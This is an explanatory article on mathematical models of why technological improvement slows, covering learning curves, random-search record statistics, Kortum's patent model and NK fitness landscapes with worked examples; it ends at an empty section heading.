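# Rugged design landscapes and models of why technological improvement slows

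## Designs, components and improvement curves

A design-search model of technological change is a mathematical model in which a technology improves because people try changed designs and keep those that work better. Economists, physicists and engineers have developed such models since the 1980s, mainly to explain a pattern in industrial records. The cost of a product tends to fall as firms make more of it, but each further reduction takes more production than the last. In the models, improvement slows because fewer of the possible changes improve a design as it gets better, and because a change that helps one part of a technology often harms another.

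*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) traces the idea of interacting parts to Herbert Simon's 1962 essay on the complexity of artifacts. In 1986 the economist John Muth modelled a single manufacturing process in which workers search at random for better techniques. Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell extended this in 2000 to several processes that affect one another's costs. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, then simplified that model enough to solve it analytically.

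### Components and interactions

A large commercial aircraft engine is the kind of design these models describe. A fan draws air in, compressors squeeze it, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas drives turbines that turn the fan and the compressors. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2003), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, studied how engineers developed one such engine. Separate teams designed the parts of the fan, the compressors and the turbines, and each team had to balance requests from the others against its own constraints. The low-pressure turbine has stationary vanes that direct the gas and rotating blades that the gas pushes, and the teams have to prevent vibration from passing from the vanes to the blades. An engineer who reshapes the vanes to guide the gas better may therefore have to alter the blades too, and the engine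 as a whole may end up no better.

The vanes and the blades are components. A component is a part of a technology, or a step in a production process, that someone can change. McNerney and colleagues give the example of moving a box across a room, a step for which a conveyor belt might replace a forklift. (Innovation researchers sometimes use the word for a piece of knowledge instead. *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* repeats one such description, in which the car joins ideas from bicycles, horse-drawn carriages and combustion engines.)

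Two components interact when changing one alters the cost or performance of the other. An interaction has a direction, so the vanes may disturb the blades without the blades disturbing the vanes. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2007), in *A Network Approach to Define Modularity of Components in Complex Products*, discuss spatial, structural, material, energy and information dependencies between parts. For example, the clearance between two engine components becomes a strong spatial dependency if it affects how the rotor behaves. A change can also spread through intermediate components to parts that do not touch the one first altered.

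Such knock-on changes are common in engineering. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001), a case study of rotorcraft at GKN Westland Helicopters, starts from the observation that a change to one part of a product usually leads to changes in others. *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* draws on 41,500 change requests that engineers generated over eight years while designing one complex sensor system.

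### Attempts and the design landscape

An attempt is one trial of a changed design. If the changed design is better than the current one, it replaces it; if not, the searcher discards it. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) describe an attempt with interacting components. Engineers modify component B, which requires them to change components C, D and E as well. If the whole artifact then performs worse, they reject the result and rework all four components until they reach an acceptable design.

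The models count the attempts made so far, usually written m. Nobody keeps such a count for a whole industry. McNerney and colleagues note that comparing a model with data therefore requires a proxy, usually cumulative production, though investment, research spending or elapsed time are also possible. Researchers disagree about which is best.

Suppose an engine had twenty components, each available in two versions. There would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible designs. Each would have twenty neighbours, which are the designs that differ from it in exactly one component. A design landscape is the set of all possible designs, arranged so that neighbours lie next to each other, with a performance value for each. The name comes from picturing performance as height.

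Local search crosses this landscape by changing one component (or very few) at a time and accepting only improvements. It can end at a local optimum, a design that no single change improves even though better designs exist elsewhere. In the engine, a hotter flame might save fuel but damage the blades. A more heat-resistant alloy for the blades would cost more and gain nothing at the old temperature. Either change alone makes the engine worse, so local search would reject each, although the two together might be a clear improvement. A landscape with many local optima is called rugged. Stuart Kauffman's NK landscapes are random landscapes for studying this problem, in which the number of interactions controls the ruggedness.

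In the simplest models, the searcher makes attempts at random. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on science and knowledge of past designs.

### The curves to explain

A performance curve is a plot of a technology's cost or performance against time, cumulative production or number of attempts. The best-known one goes back to 1936, when Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic axes his graphs looked straight, as Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts. A straight line on such axes is a power law:

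c(y) ∝ y^(−α)

In this relation, known as Wright's law, c is the cost of a unit, y is cumulative production, and α is the improvement exponent. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−α), called the progress ratio. McNerney and colleagues give 80% as a typical value, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32. Each doubling then cuts the cost by 20%, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 80% as much as the 200th.

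Mishina's own case is the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. The five aircraft that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. A power law fitted to the monthly data gives a drop of 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, or a progress ratio of about 72%. The fit looks good but calls for caution, because labour per airframe rose again when Boeing cut back production, reaching 21,357 hours in December 1944, although cumulative output can only rise. Mishina also points out that cumulative output and the rate of output usually grow together, which makes it hard to separate learning from ordinary economies of scale by statistics alone.

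Wright's curves are also difficult to use as evidence about design search because the design of the aeroplane stayed fixed. He explained them by the growing proficiency of the workers, fewer changes to disconcert them, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work. A search model can still apply if the components are the steps of production and the attempts are new ways of doing each step, but that is an interpretation, and a power law in the data does not establish it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that advocates of large-scale public support for an industry often rely on a causal reading of the learning curve, arguing that extra production will push the industry down the curve until it can compete.

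In 1965, Gordon Moore plotted a series of new chip designs against time and found that the number of components on a silicon chip was doubling every year, a pace that later slowed to every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost falls, or its performance rises, by a constant percentage each year. Such exponential trends also occur outside computing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the general form to historical data on 53 technologies. Basnet and Magee report exponential improvement in 27 technological domains, at rates from 3% to 65% a year.

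Wright's law makes progress depend on cumulative production, while the general form of Moore's law makes it depend on time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared them on 62 technologies by hindcasting, fitting each formula to the data up to a certain year and checking its forecasts against later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws probably perform similarly because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every data set Nagy and colleagues used. If production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed cost reduction per doubling is also a fixed cost reduction per interval, so the two laws give the same curve, as Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades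 earlier.

Moore's law and experience curves do not always fit the data equally well. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) used patents as one measure of effort in 28 domains. An exponential against time fit well in all 28, but a power law against patents fit equally well in fewer than half. They conclude that Moore's law better describes long-term change across many designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design in a given factory.

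The S-curve is a third common shape, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* discusses S-shaped models of chip progress, in which growth rates fall as the technology matures, and lists technological, physical and economic factors as possible causes. The shape alone does not show which of these is responsible. Some technologies go through several phases of growth, so performance may rise again after levelling off.

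### What counts as slowing

People who say that a technology's improvement has slowed may mean different things. One engineer may mean that each attempt now brings a smaller gain, and another that the search has stopped at a local optimum. A buyer or forecaster is more likely to mean that the percentage gain per year has fallen.

A technology can improve by a constant percentage each year even as the gain per attempt shrinks. Take a technology that costs $100 after its first 100 attempts and has a progress ratio of 80%, meaning that each doubling of total attempts cuts its cost by 20%. In one industry total attempts double every year, while in another engineers make 100 attempts a year.

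| Year | Total attempts (doubling) | Cost | Average saving per attempt | Fall in cost that year | Total attempts (steady) | Cost | Fall in cost that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $100.00 | – | – | 100 | $100.00 | – |
| 1 | 200 | $80.00 | 20.0 cents | 20% | 200 | $80.00 | 20% |
| 2 | 400 | $64.00 | 8.0 cents | 20% | 300 | $70.21 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 800 | $51.20 | 3.2 cents | 20% | 400 | $64.00 | 8.8% |
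| 4 | 1,600 | $40.96 | 1.3 cents | 20% | 500 | $59.56 | 6.9% |

Where attempts double each year, the average saving per attempt drops from 20 cents in the first year to little more than one cent in the fourth. Some of that drop only reflects the lower price, but the saving also shrinks as a share of current cost, from about 0.2% per attempt to 0.025%. Buyers don't notice the decline, because the product still gets 20% cheaper every year. Keeping that rate steady takes 800 attempts in the fourth year, against 100 in the first. Where attempts stay at 100 a year, the underlying law is the same, but the yearly improvement falls by almost two-thirds.

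At a local optimum, no single-component change improves the design, however many changes the industry tries in a year. An outside observer can find this hard to distinguish from very slow progress. According to Basnet and Magee, Muth argued that the data for fixed designs level off and eventually show no further improvement. He explained this by random search through a fixed set of possibilities, with no interactions between components.

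The models produce different kinds of slowing. Random draws alone make gains per attempt shrink. Local search on a rugged NK landscape eventually stops. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, progress continues at a long-run rate that depends on design complexity, their measure of how many components a change disturbs. None of these results requires a physical limit. Near a physical limit, gains shrink because little improvement is left, whereas in a search model they can shrink even when far better designs exist, because the searcher seldom finds them.

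This difference matters a good deal for a searcher much faster than human engineers. Suppose it could make in a day all the attempts that an engine maker's staff make in ten years. If the engine were close to a ceiling, most of that speed would be useless. If search were the obstacle, the effect would be less clear. The engine might improve thousands of times faster, or the searcher might use up the easy improvements in the first hour and then make slow progress or none. The outcome could also change if the searcher knew which changes were likely to work, or could redesign the engine so that its components affected one another less.

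## Why random search slows down by itself

John Muth set out his one-component model in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). In each attempt, the firm draws a production method at random from a fixed population of possibilities, and it keeps the cheapest found so far. This is blind search, meaning that attempts are random and use no knowledge of which changes are likely to work. Past failures don't change how the firm picks its next attempt.

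### The expected cost after m attempts

Suppose that the costs of all possible methods lie evenly between 0 and 1, and that the firm starts at 1, the worst cost. After m attempts its cost is the lowest of m random numbers. The lowest number exceeds some value x only if every one of the m draws exceeds x, which happens with probability (1 − x)^m. Adding up these probabilities over all values of x gives the average:

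expected cost = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)^m dx = 1/(m + 1)

One attempt brings the expected cost to 0.5, nine bring it to 0.1, and 99 bring it to 0.01. The firm needs another 900 attempts to reach 0.001.

A rougher derivation makes the cause of the slowing easier to see. If the current cost is c, a new draw is cheaper with probability c. The cheaper draws lie evenly between 0 and c, so a successful one saves c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is the product of the two:

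dc/dm = −c²/2

As the cost falls, successes become rarer and each one saves less money. McNerney and colleagues describe this as a competition between two exponentials. The cost shrinks exponentially with each success, but the wait for the next success grows exponentially, and the combination produces a power law.

Starting from a cost of 1, the equation has the solution 2/(m + 2). This falls as 1/m, like the exact answer, but after many attempts it is about twice as high. The discrepancy arises because the equation squares the average cost, whereas the true expected saving depends on the average of the squared cost. Some searches are luckier than others, which makes the second quantity about twice the first. (McNerney and colleagues write that the shortcut underestimates the amplitude. In this case it overestimates the cost.)

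Muth also claimed that random search explains why costs may fall more slowly at first than the later trend implies. In the uniform example, doubling the number of attempts from one to two cuts the expected cost by only a third, while doubling from ten to twenty cuts it by 48%, and later doublings cut it by almost exactly half. If even the cheapest method costs something, costs also level off, as Muth said they do for fixed designs. With costs between 0.2 and 1, the expected cost is 0.28 after nine attempts and 0.208 after 99, which is close to the floor of 0.2. The floor causes this final levelling off, but the search causes the earlier decline in absolute savings.

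### How often an attempt succeeds

Statisticians call a draw that beats all earlier draws a record. Any of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth is a record with probability 1/n. (The first always counts as one.) The expected number of records in m draws is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m ≈ ln m + 0.577

an approximation that *Extremes and Records* (2019) also gives. The sum is about 2.9 after ten draws, 5.2 after a hundred, 7.5 after a thousand and 14.4 after a million. The last 999,000 of those million attempts bring about seven improvements, slightly fewer than the first thousand.

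These numbers do not depend on the distribution of costs, provided that the draws are independent and there are no ties, which *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) describes as remarkable. Two engineers who disagreed about how many good designs exist would still expect the same number of improvements from blind search, and would disagree only about the size of each one.

Successes also come irregularly, as Muth noted of real cost reductions. If the latest one came at attempt 1,000, there is a 50% chance of no further success by attempt 2,000 and a 10% chance of none by attempt 10,000. The average wait is infinite, because a small share of waits are extraordinarily long. The timing of past successes is easier to estimate, since the one before the latest typically came about halfway through the search so far. *Records in a changing world* describes such successes, or records,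 as predictable only with hindsight in this sense. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached a physical ceiling.

### How much each success gains

McNerney and colleagues describe the distribution of costs by a difficulty exponent, γ. They assume that, for small c, the chance that a random version of a component costs less than c is proportional to c^γ. Evenly distributed costs correspond to γ = 1, and a higher γ means that very cheap versions are rarer. With a single component, the expected cost eventually falls as m^(−1/γ), so the improvement exponent α is 1/γ. (Interactions between components reduce α further.)

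| γ | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Total attempts needed to cut it tenfold | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many | 71% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many | 79% |

Evenly distributed costs would thus give much faster improvement than the typical progress ratio of 80% implies. A single component needs a γ of about 3 to match that ratio.

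McNerney and colleagues point out that their assumption covers any distribution with a valid power-series expansion at zero cost. This is quite general mathematically, but it is a strong claim about technology. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one method in a million costs less than a millionth as much as the worst. If performance is measured as output per dollar, the same assumption implies that the chance of a random design exceeding performance x falls as x^(−γ). This is a Pareto distribution, which has a thick upper tail and is often used by economists to fit large incomes.

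Performance need not have a Pareto tail. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, considers the number of independent draws multiplied by the chance that the next draw beats the best so far. He proves that, as the draws accumulate, this product settles into a fixed distribution with an average of 1, whatever continuous distribution the draws come from. After m draws, the best performance is therefore typically near the level that a single draw has a 1-in-m chance of exceeding. How fast this level rises with m depends on how quickly designs become rarer as performance increases.

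In an exponential tail, the chance that a draw exceeds a given level of performance falls by the same factor with each extra unit of performance, whereas in a Pareto tail it falls by the same factor with each doubling. The best performance in m draws therefore grows with log m in an exponential tail. In a Pareto tail, if the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β), it grows as a power law, m^(1/β). The last column below compares the level that one draw in a million exceeds with the level that one in a thousand exceeds.

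| Distribution of performance | Growth of the best after m attempts | Gain from a thousandfold increase in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, β = 3 | m^(1/3) | 10 times |
| Standard lognormal | roughly exp(√(2 log m)) | 5.3 times |
| Exponential | log m | 2 times |
| Normal, measured from its mean | √(log m) | 1.5 times |
| Gompertz, β = 1 (thinner than exponential) | log(log m) | 1.3 times |

Every row has the same number of successes, so the rows differ only in the size of those successes. Evenson and Kislev worked out the exponential case for crop breeding in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), ten years before Muth. In their case, the expected best yield rises with the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Similar mathematics applies to random multi-start optimisation, in which a computer starts from many random points and keeps the best result. Dan and Umetani (2022) derived power-law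 formulas for its expected rate of improvement.

### Kortum's model of research and patents

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, the economist Samuel Kortum (1997) used random search to explain a puzzle about American industry. Research employment had risen sharply over forty years, yet the yearly number of patents had stayed roughly constant and productivity growth had not increased. In his model, researchers sample possible production techniques from probability distributions, and patentable techniques become harder to find as the best known ones improve.

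Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), the working paper that preceded the article, bases its derivation on the record rule. An idea for a product earns a patent if it beats all earlier ideas for that product, so the nth idea succeeds with probability 1/n. The yearly number of patents per product then roughly equals the growth rate of the total number of ideas. If researchers produced one idea per product each year, they would earn about one patent per hundred products in the hundredth year. If research grew by 4% a year, patents would settle at about four per hundred products a year, however many researchers there were.

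This holds for any continuous distribution of ideas, but the prediction for productivity depends on the distribution. To get steady productivity growth from a steady number of patents, Kortum required a patent's percentage gain to follow the same distribution at every level of technology. Given that a draw beats the current level x, its chance of exceeding xy must then equal the chance that any draw exceeds y. Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution, which is a power law, meets this condition for all x and y.

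Productivity growth is then a constant, λ, times the growth rate of accumulated research. In the working paper, Kortum noted that econometric estimates of λ were generally below 0.1. If λ is 0.1, research accumulating at 4% a year raises productivity by 0.4% a year. When he calibrated the model to such estimates, industrial research accounted for 10–20% of observed productivity growth. The published article, with its own calibration, reports a social return to research of over 20%.

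The patent figures that inspired the model have since changed. Kortum reported in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that applications rose sharply from the mid-1980s. Jones notes that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019, when the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. He calculates that the rise in patents would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth in Kortum's model, and nothing like that happened.

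The dispute is partly about what to count. Kortum leaves out foreign inventors because their patents mostly result from research done abroad, while Jones counts them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses. Legal changes may also have altered what a patent represents. But between 1950 and 1990, before most of those changes, patenting grew in 121 of the 129 technology classes Jones examined.

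The rise in patents is a problem for Kortum's assumptions taken together, but it does not refute the record rule. The rule gives a constant number of patents only if accumulated attempts grow at a constant percentage rate. If that rate increases, so does the number of records, whatever the distribution. This happens in Jones's model, where the number of recipes grows far faster than the number of researchers.

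### The evidence for the tail

Nobody has directly observed the tail that these models need. Muth criticised earlier theories for assuming what they tried to explain, but his approach is open to a similar charge, because it assumes a power law in the distribution of costs to produce a power law in the learning curve. McNerney and colleagues concede that γ is hard to measure independently, because it reflects both the difficulty of the problem and the effectiveness of the inventors. If a researcher chooses γ to match the slope of a learning curve, the match is not evidence for the model.

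Kortum defends assuming a Pareto distribution on the grounds that, within his model, no other kind reconciles flat patenting with steady productivity growth. He acknowledged in a footnote that direct evidence was lacking. In 1965, F. M. Scherer had fitted a Pareto distribution to the value of patents to their owners, but Kortum's model concerns their value to society. Jones accepts that Kortum may be right, but is uneasy about assuming a Pareto tail. Exponential growth can itself generate Pareto distributions, so finding one in economic data would not show whether it caused growth or resulted from it. Jones instead combines thinner tails with a much faster increase in the number of draws.

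### A fixed distribution and independent attempts

The record rule holds whatever the shape of the distribution's tail, but only if every attempt is drawn from the same distribution. Evenson and Kislev give an example in which the distribution changed. A breeding station in Barbados developed sugarcane from random crossings between 1880 and 1939. It released ten important commercial varieties from 1902 to 1912, but only one from 1914 to 1928, and one more (with three minor ones) by 1939. In 1929 the station also began crossing plants selected for desired traits, which produced 14 commercially important varieties in about ten years.

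During that decade, the old programme tested 13,000 seedlings per successful variety. The new one tested 1,800 per success for its first five varieties and 2,700 for the next nine. This increase fits diminishing returns within one population, though two averages cannot establish a 1/n rule. The difference between the programmes is much larger and came from changing the population the breeders searched.

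In Evenson and Kislev's model, search in a fixed distribution eventually stops because another trial costs more than its expected benefit. If basic research raises the whole distribution at a constant rate, and the number of trials per period stays constant, crop yields eventually improve at that same rate. *Innovation as a search process*, a Brown University lecture note on Kortum's model, similarly concludes that industrial growth falls towards zero with a fixed distribution and a constant number of researchers. But researchers learn where to look as technology advances. If the worst new discovery always has a fixed fraction of the current best productivity, innovations arrive at a constant rate and growth does not slow. According to the note, Kortum's 1997 model also lets the distribution improve with research.

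Jones defends a fixed distribution by arguing that it can include all past, present and future technologies. People could not have evaluated the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors existed, but he treats this as a constraint on the order in which people reach designs. The record rule then holds only if the designs people reach later are no better on average than the earlier ones.

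Blind search also makes no use of information from failed trials. Merely remembering failures doesn't prevent the slowdown. If a firm tries a finite list of methods in random order and never repeats one, the nth is still the best so far with probability 1/n, until the list runs out. To do better, the firm has to infer something about untested methods from the tested ones. Jovanovic (1995) models this kind of learning, with workers whose actions improve as evidence accumulates about which action is best. Such learning can slow down too. In a common formula that he quotes, the rate of improvement is proportional to the remaining gap between current and maximum efficiency.

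The assumption of independent draws is probably the least realistic for engineering, where a new design is usually a modification of an existing one. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) considers a symmetric random walk, in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. The chance that one record immediately follows another is 1/2, even late in the process. With independent draws, that chance is about one in a million after a million attempts. Jones expects his results to extend to correlated draws if the correlation dies off quickly, because blocks of similar designs would then behave like single draws. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions could change if attempts started from the current design. However, a random walk is too optimistic a model of modifying existing designs, because its upward steps stay equally likely at any height, whereas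 a change to a highly refined engine is more likely to do harm than a change to a crude one.

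## NK landscapes and why local search stops

A model in which each attempt modifies the current design must specify how a design's performance relates to that of its neighbours. The NK model does this with two numbers: N, the number of components, and K, the number of other components that affect each component's contribution to performance. Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed it in the late 1980s to study biological evolution, with genes as the components and fitness as the performance. Researchers studying technology and management later adopted it.

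### The model, with an example

In the usual version, each component has two possible states, 0 and 1. Campos and Fontanari (2018), in *Predictability of the imitative learning trajectories*, define the performance of a design x as the average contribution of its components:

F(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + ... + f_N(x)] / N

The contribution f_i depends on the state of component i and on the states of K others, which the modeller picks at random. (Mathematicians often arrange the components in a ring and use the next K instead.) These K + 1 components have 2^(K+1) possible combinations, and the modeller assigns each a random value of f_i between 0 and 1. The values stay fixed during the search. With N = 20 and K = 3, 320 random numbers determine the performance of all 1,048,576 designs.

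Changing one component replaces, on average, K + 1 of the N contributions with new random numbers. Neighbouring designs therefore perform similarly if K is small. If K is N − 1, its maximum, every contribution changes, and a design's performance gives no information about its neighbours' performance.

A much simplified engine with N = 3 and K = 1 has three components: the flame, the turbine blades and the system that cools the blades. Each has an old version (0) and a new version (1). The new versions are a hotter flame, blades of heat-resistant alloy, and stronger cooling. Each component's contribution depends on its own version and that of one other component. The flame's contribution also depends on the blades, the blades' on the cooling, and the cooling's on the flame. Design 110 has the new flame and blades but the old cooling. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

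| Design | Flame | Blades | Cooling | Performance | Better neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | none (local optimum) |
| 001 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 000, 011, 101 |
| 010 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 000, 110 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 100, 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 111 |
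| 111 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.77 | none (best design) |

A firm that starts with 011 has only one improvement available, the hotter flame, which takes it to 111, the best design. Another firm starts with 100 and has two possible improvements. Going back to the old flame gives 000 and raises performance to 0.60, while adding the new blades gives 110 and raises it to only 0.53. If the firm takes the larger gain, it ends at 000, where local search can't improve the engine any further, but from 110 it could have added the new cooling and reached 111.

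A firm at 000 would not improve its design by changing two components at once, because all three designs that differ from 000 in two components are also worse. It would have to change all three components at once.

### From one peak to thousands

With K = 0, components do not interact, and the best design has the better version of every component. Any other design has at least one component in its worse version, so it has a better neighbour. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and local search always reaches it. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so the peak's performance is about 0.67 however many components there are. Simulations in *On Sexual Selection* (2021) gave 0.66.

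Search slows down even here. In a random starting design with 100 components, about 50 are in their worse version. If each attempt changes one component at random, the first improvement takes two attempts on average and the last takes 100. The whole search takes about 450 attempts.

At the other extreme, K = N − 1, the performances of all designs are independent random numbers. A design is a local optimum if it is the best of a group of N + 1 designs, namely itself and its N neighbours. Each member of the group is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 1/(N + 1). As Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, point out, the expected number of local optima is then

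2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 20, this is about 49,900 local optima. Their formula for a searcher that also tries every pair of changes gives about 4,970, a tenth as many, but that searcher has to check 210 alternatives to each design instead of 20.

Between the extremes, the number of local optima rises with K. Campos and Fontanari generated one landscape with 12 components, and so 4,096 designs, for each of four values of K. They found one local optimum for K = 0, 15 for K = 2, 47 for K = 4 and 292 for K = 11, where the formula gives an average of 315. The number also depends on which components interact, as Buzas and Dinitz (2013) showed in *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes*, where they derived a formula for the expected number of local optima. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) also examines how the pattern of interactions affects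 the number.

With so many local optima, local search soon reaches one. Suppose that K = N − 1 and that the search begins at the worst design, so that all N neighbours are better. The searcher tries neighbours at random and moves to the first better one. On average, this lies halfway between the current design and the best one in rank. About half of the new design's neighbours are then better than it, after another step about a quarter, and so on. After k steps the expected number of better neighbours is about N/2^k, which falls to one when

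k = log₂ N

This gives about ten steps for a thousand components and twenty for a million. Kauffman and Levin note that this estimate is too high because it treats every step as average. The natural logarithm of the remaining share falls by one per step on average, so the number of steps grows like ln N, about 30% more slowly than log₂ N.

Local search takes more attempts than steps, because each step takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. The steps together take roughly N attempts, and confirming that no neighbour is better takes up to N more. With a thousand fully interacting components (N = 1,000), local search would end after about two thousand attempts. Searching faster would reach the local optimum sooner but would not improve it.

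Always moving to the best neighbour shortens the walk further, because the best of N neighbours is already near the top of the ranking. Kauffman and Levin calculate that such walks last fewer than two steps on average. A searcher that accepts only improvements can reach only a tiny part of the landscape, whatever rule it uses to choose among them. For N = 64, Kauffman and Levin roughly estimate that a searcher starting from a poor design can reach at most about two million of the landscape's 3 × 10¹⁷ or so local optima.

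### The complexity catastrophe

When K = N − 1, local search ends closer to an average design as a technology gains components. The performance of each design is then an average of N random numbers, and such averages cluster more tightly around 0.5 as N grows, with a standard deviation of 0.289/√N. A local optimum is the best of N + 1 such averages, but the extra draws that come with a larger N do not make up for the shrinking spread. A typical local optimum has a performance of about 0.62 for N = 20, 0.57 for N = 100 and 0.53 for N = 1,000.

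Kauffman called this the complexity catastrophe. It happens even though the landscape contains good designs. The best of 2^N independent averages tends to about 0.82 as N grows, so a far better design exists.

Kauffman and Levin noted that the result requires a distribution of performance whose upper tail thins out quickly as N grows, as it does for averages of many random numbers. They also wrote that the result might not hold for landscapes with suitable correlations between neighbours. In NK landscapes, the outcome depends on whether K grows with N.

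If K stays small and fixed, the catastrophe does not occur. Evans and Steinsaltz, in the early 2000s, and Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, independently proved results of this kind for rings in which each component interacts with the next K. They showed that the number of local optima still grows exponentially with N, but that their average performance settles at a constant level.

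Evans and Steinsaltz calculated exact values for K = 1 with contributions drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and no upper limit. In a large landscape, a typical local optimum has an average contribution of 1.62, compared with 1.79 for the best design. Local search thus achieves almost four-fifths of the possible gain over a random design, however large N is. With K = 0, even the best design would reach only 1.5. A few interactions can improve the final result because they give each component more combinations to choose from. The simulations in *On Sexual Selection* also produced more and higher peaks at low K.

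Durrett and Limic explain why large landscapes with a small K stay manageable. Some components have a version that is better whatever the adjacent components are, and every local optimum must include that version. When K = 1, these components, called cut points, divide the ring into stretches that engineers could optimise independently, so a poor choice in one stretch doesn't affect the others. Adding components to the ring creates more stretches without making any of them harder to optimise.

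For the same reason, the local optima tend to lie near the best design. In one simulation with N = 256 and K = 1, Durrett and Limic counted about 70 trillion local optima. None differed from the best design in more than 120 components, and a typical one differed in 40 to 75. Two random designs would differ in about 128.

A rough argument in the same paper shows what happens as K increases. Divide the components into separate blocks of K + 1, with every component in a block affecting all the others. Each block is then a small landscape of the fully interacting kind, and a local optimum exceeds the average by an amount proportional to

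√(log(K + 1) / (K + 1))

This expression does not depend on N. With contributions between 0 and 1, a local optimum would have a performance of about 0.64 for K = 9 and 0.57 for K = 99, whether the technology had a thousand components or a million. For ordinary NK landscapes, in which the blocks overlap, Durrett and Limic offer the formula as a reasonable guess, having proved only part of what is required to establish it.

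In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, Chen and Tang (2025) studied landscapes in which K is a fixed share of N, so a technology with twice as many components has twice as many interactions per component. They proved that, with normally distributed contributions, the best design approaches the same level as N grows, whatever that share is. This level is about 1.18 standard deviations above the average contribution. The landscape also contains exponentially many designs that are almost as good but differ from one another in about half their components. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) had already proved that there are many such designs, but not that their number grows exponentially.

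These excellent designs do little to help local search. Chen and Tang show that, close enough to the highest possible performance, a searcher can't get from one to another by small changes without passing through clearly worse designs. At a given lower level of performance, connecting paths do exist if K is a small enough share of N.

The complexity catastrophe depends mainly on the number of interactions per component. A technology could grow from a hundred parts to ten thousand and still avoid it if each part affected only a few others.

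### Long jumps

A searcher stuck at a local optimum can try changing many components at once. Kauffman and Levin compare this with moving around the Alps. A metre away, the altitude is almost the same, but fifty kilometres away it could be almost anything. A long enough jump lands on a design whose performance is unrelated to that of the current one. Because such jumps can reach any design, no local optimum can stop the search.

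However, the searcher is back to random draws, so successes become rarer, as in blind search. Kauffman and Levin estimate that the wait doubles after each success, which gives about log₂ G successes after G attempts. Under the exact record rule, each doubling of attempts adds about 0.69 successes, compared with one under their approximation.

They tested the prediction on the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. With 100 cities and random rearrangements of the route, each doubling of the search time produced about 0.8 improvements, which is between the two values and somewhat nearer to the record rule's. Since the problem was not built as an NK landscape, the result supports the argument for long jumps in general.

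When each attempt exchanged the positions of two cities, the search improved rapidly but stopped after about 60 successes. With two or three exchanges per attempt, it kept finding improvements. Progress was slower with four exchanges, and slower still with fully random rearrangements. Kauffman and Levin suggest that the longer jumps lost earlier gains by leaving a good region of the landscape and starting again elsewhere.

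On a smooth landscape, random search needs far more attempts than local search. With K = 0 and N = 100, local search finds the best design in about 450 attempts, as calculated above. A randomly chosen design has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being the best, so random search would need about 10³⁰ attempts.

Long jumps do not avoid the complexity catastrophe either. Kauffman and Levin simulated networks of genes that switched one another on and off, and selected the networks whose activity came closest to a target pattern. In each generation they changed half of the connections in every network but the best. Random networks matched about half of the pattern. After 100 generations, the average match was 88% for networks of 20 genes, 77% for 50 genes and 67% for 100 genes.

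Kauffman and Levin use the two kinds of search together to describe how a technology develops. Long jumps work best at the beginning, when most designs are poor and a radical change is as likely to help as to harm. As long jumps become less successful, small improvements take over until the search reaches a local optimum. Further progress then requires a rare jump that lands on the slope of a higher hill. They give the example of the bicycle. Soon after the first crude model, people could easily think of very different ways to improve it, but later even minor improvements were hard to find.

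### How far to search

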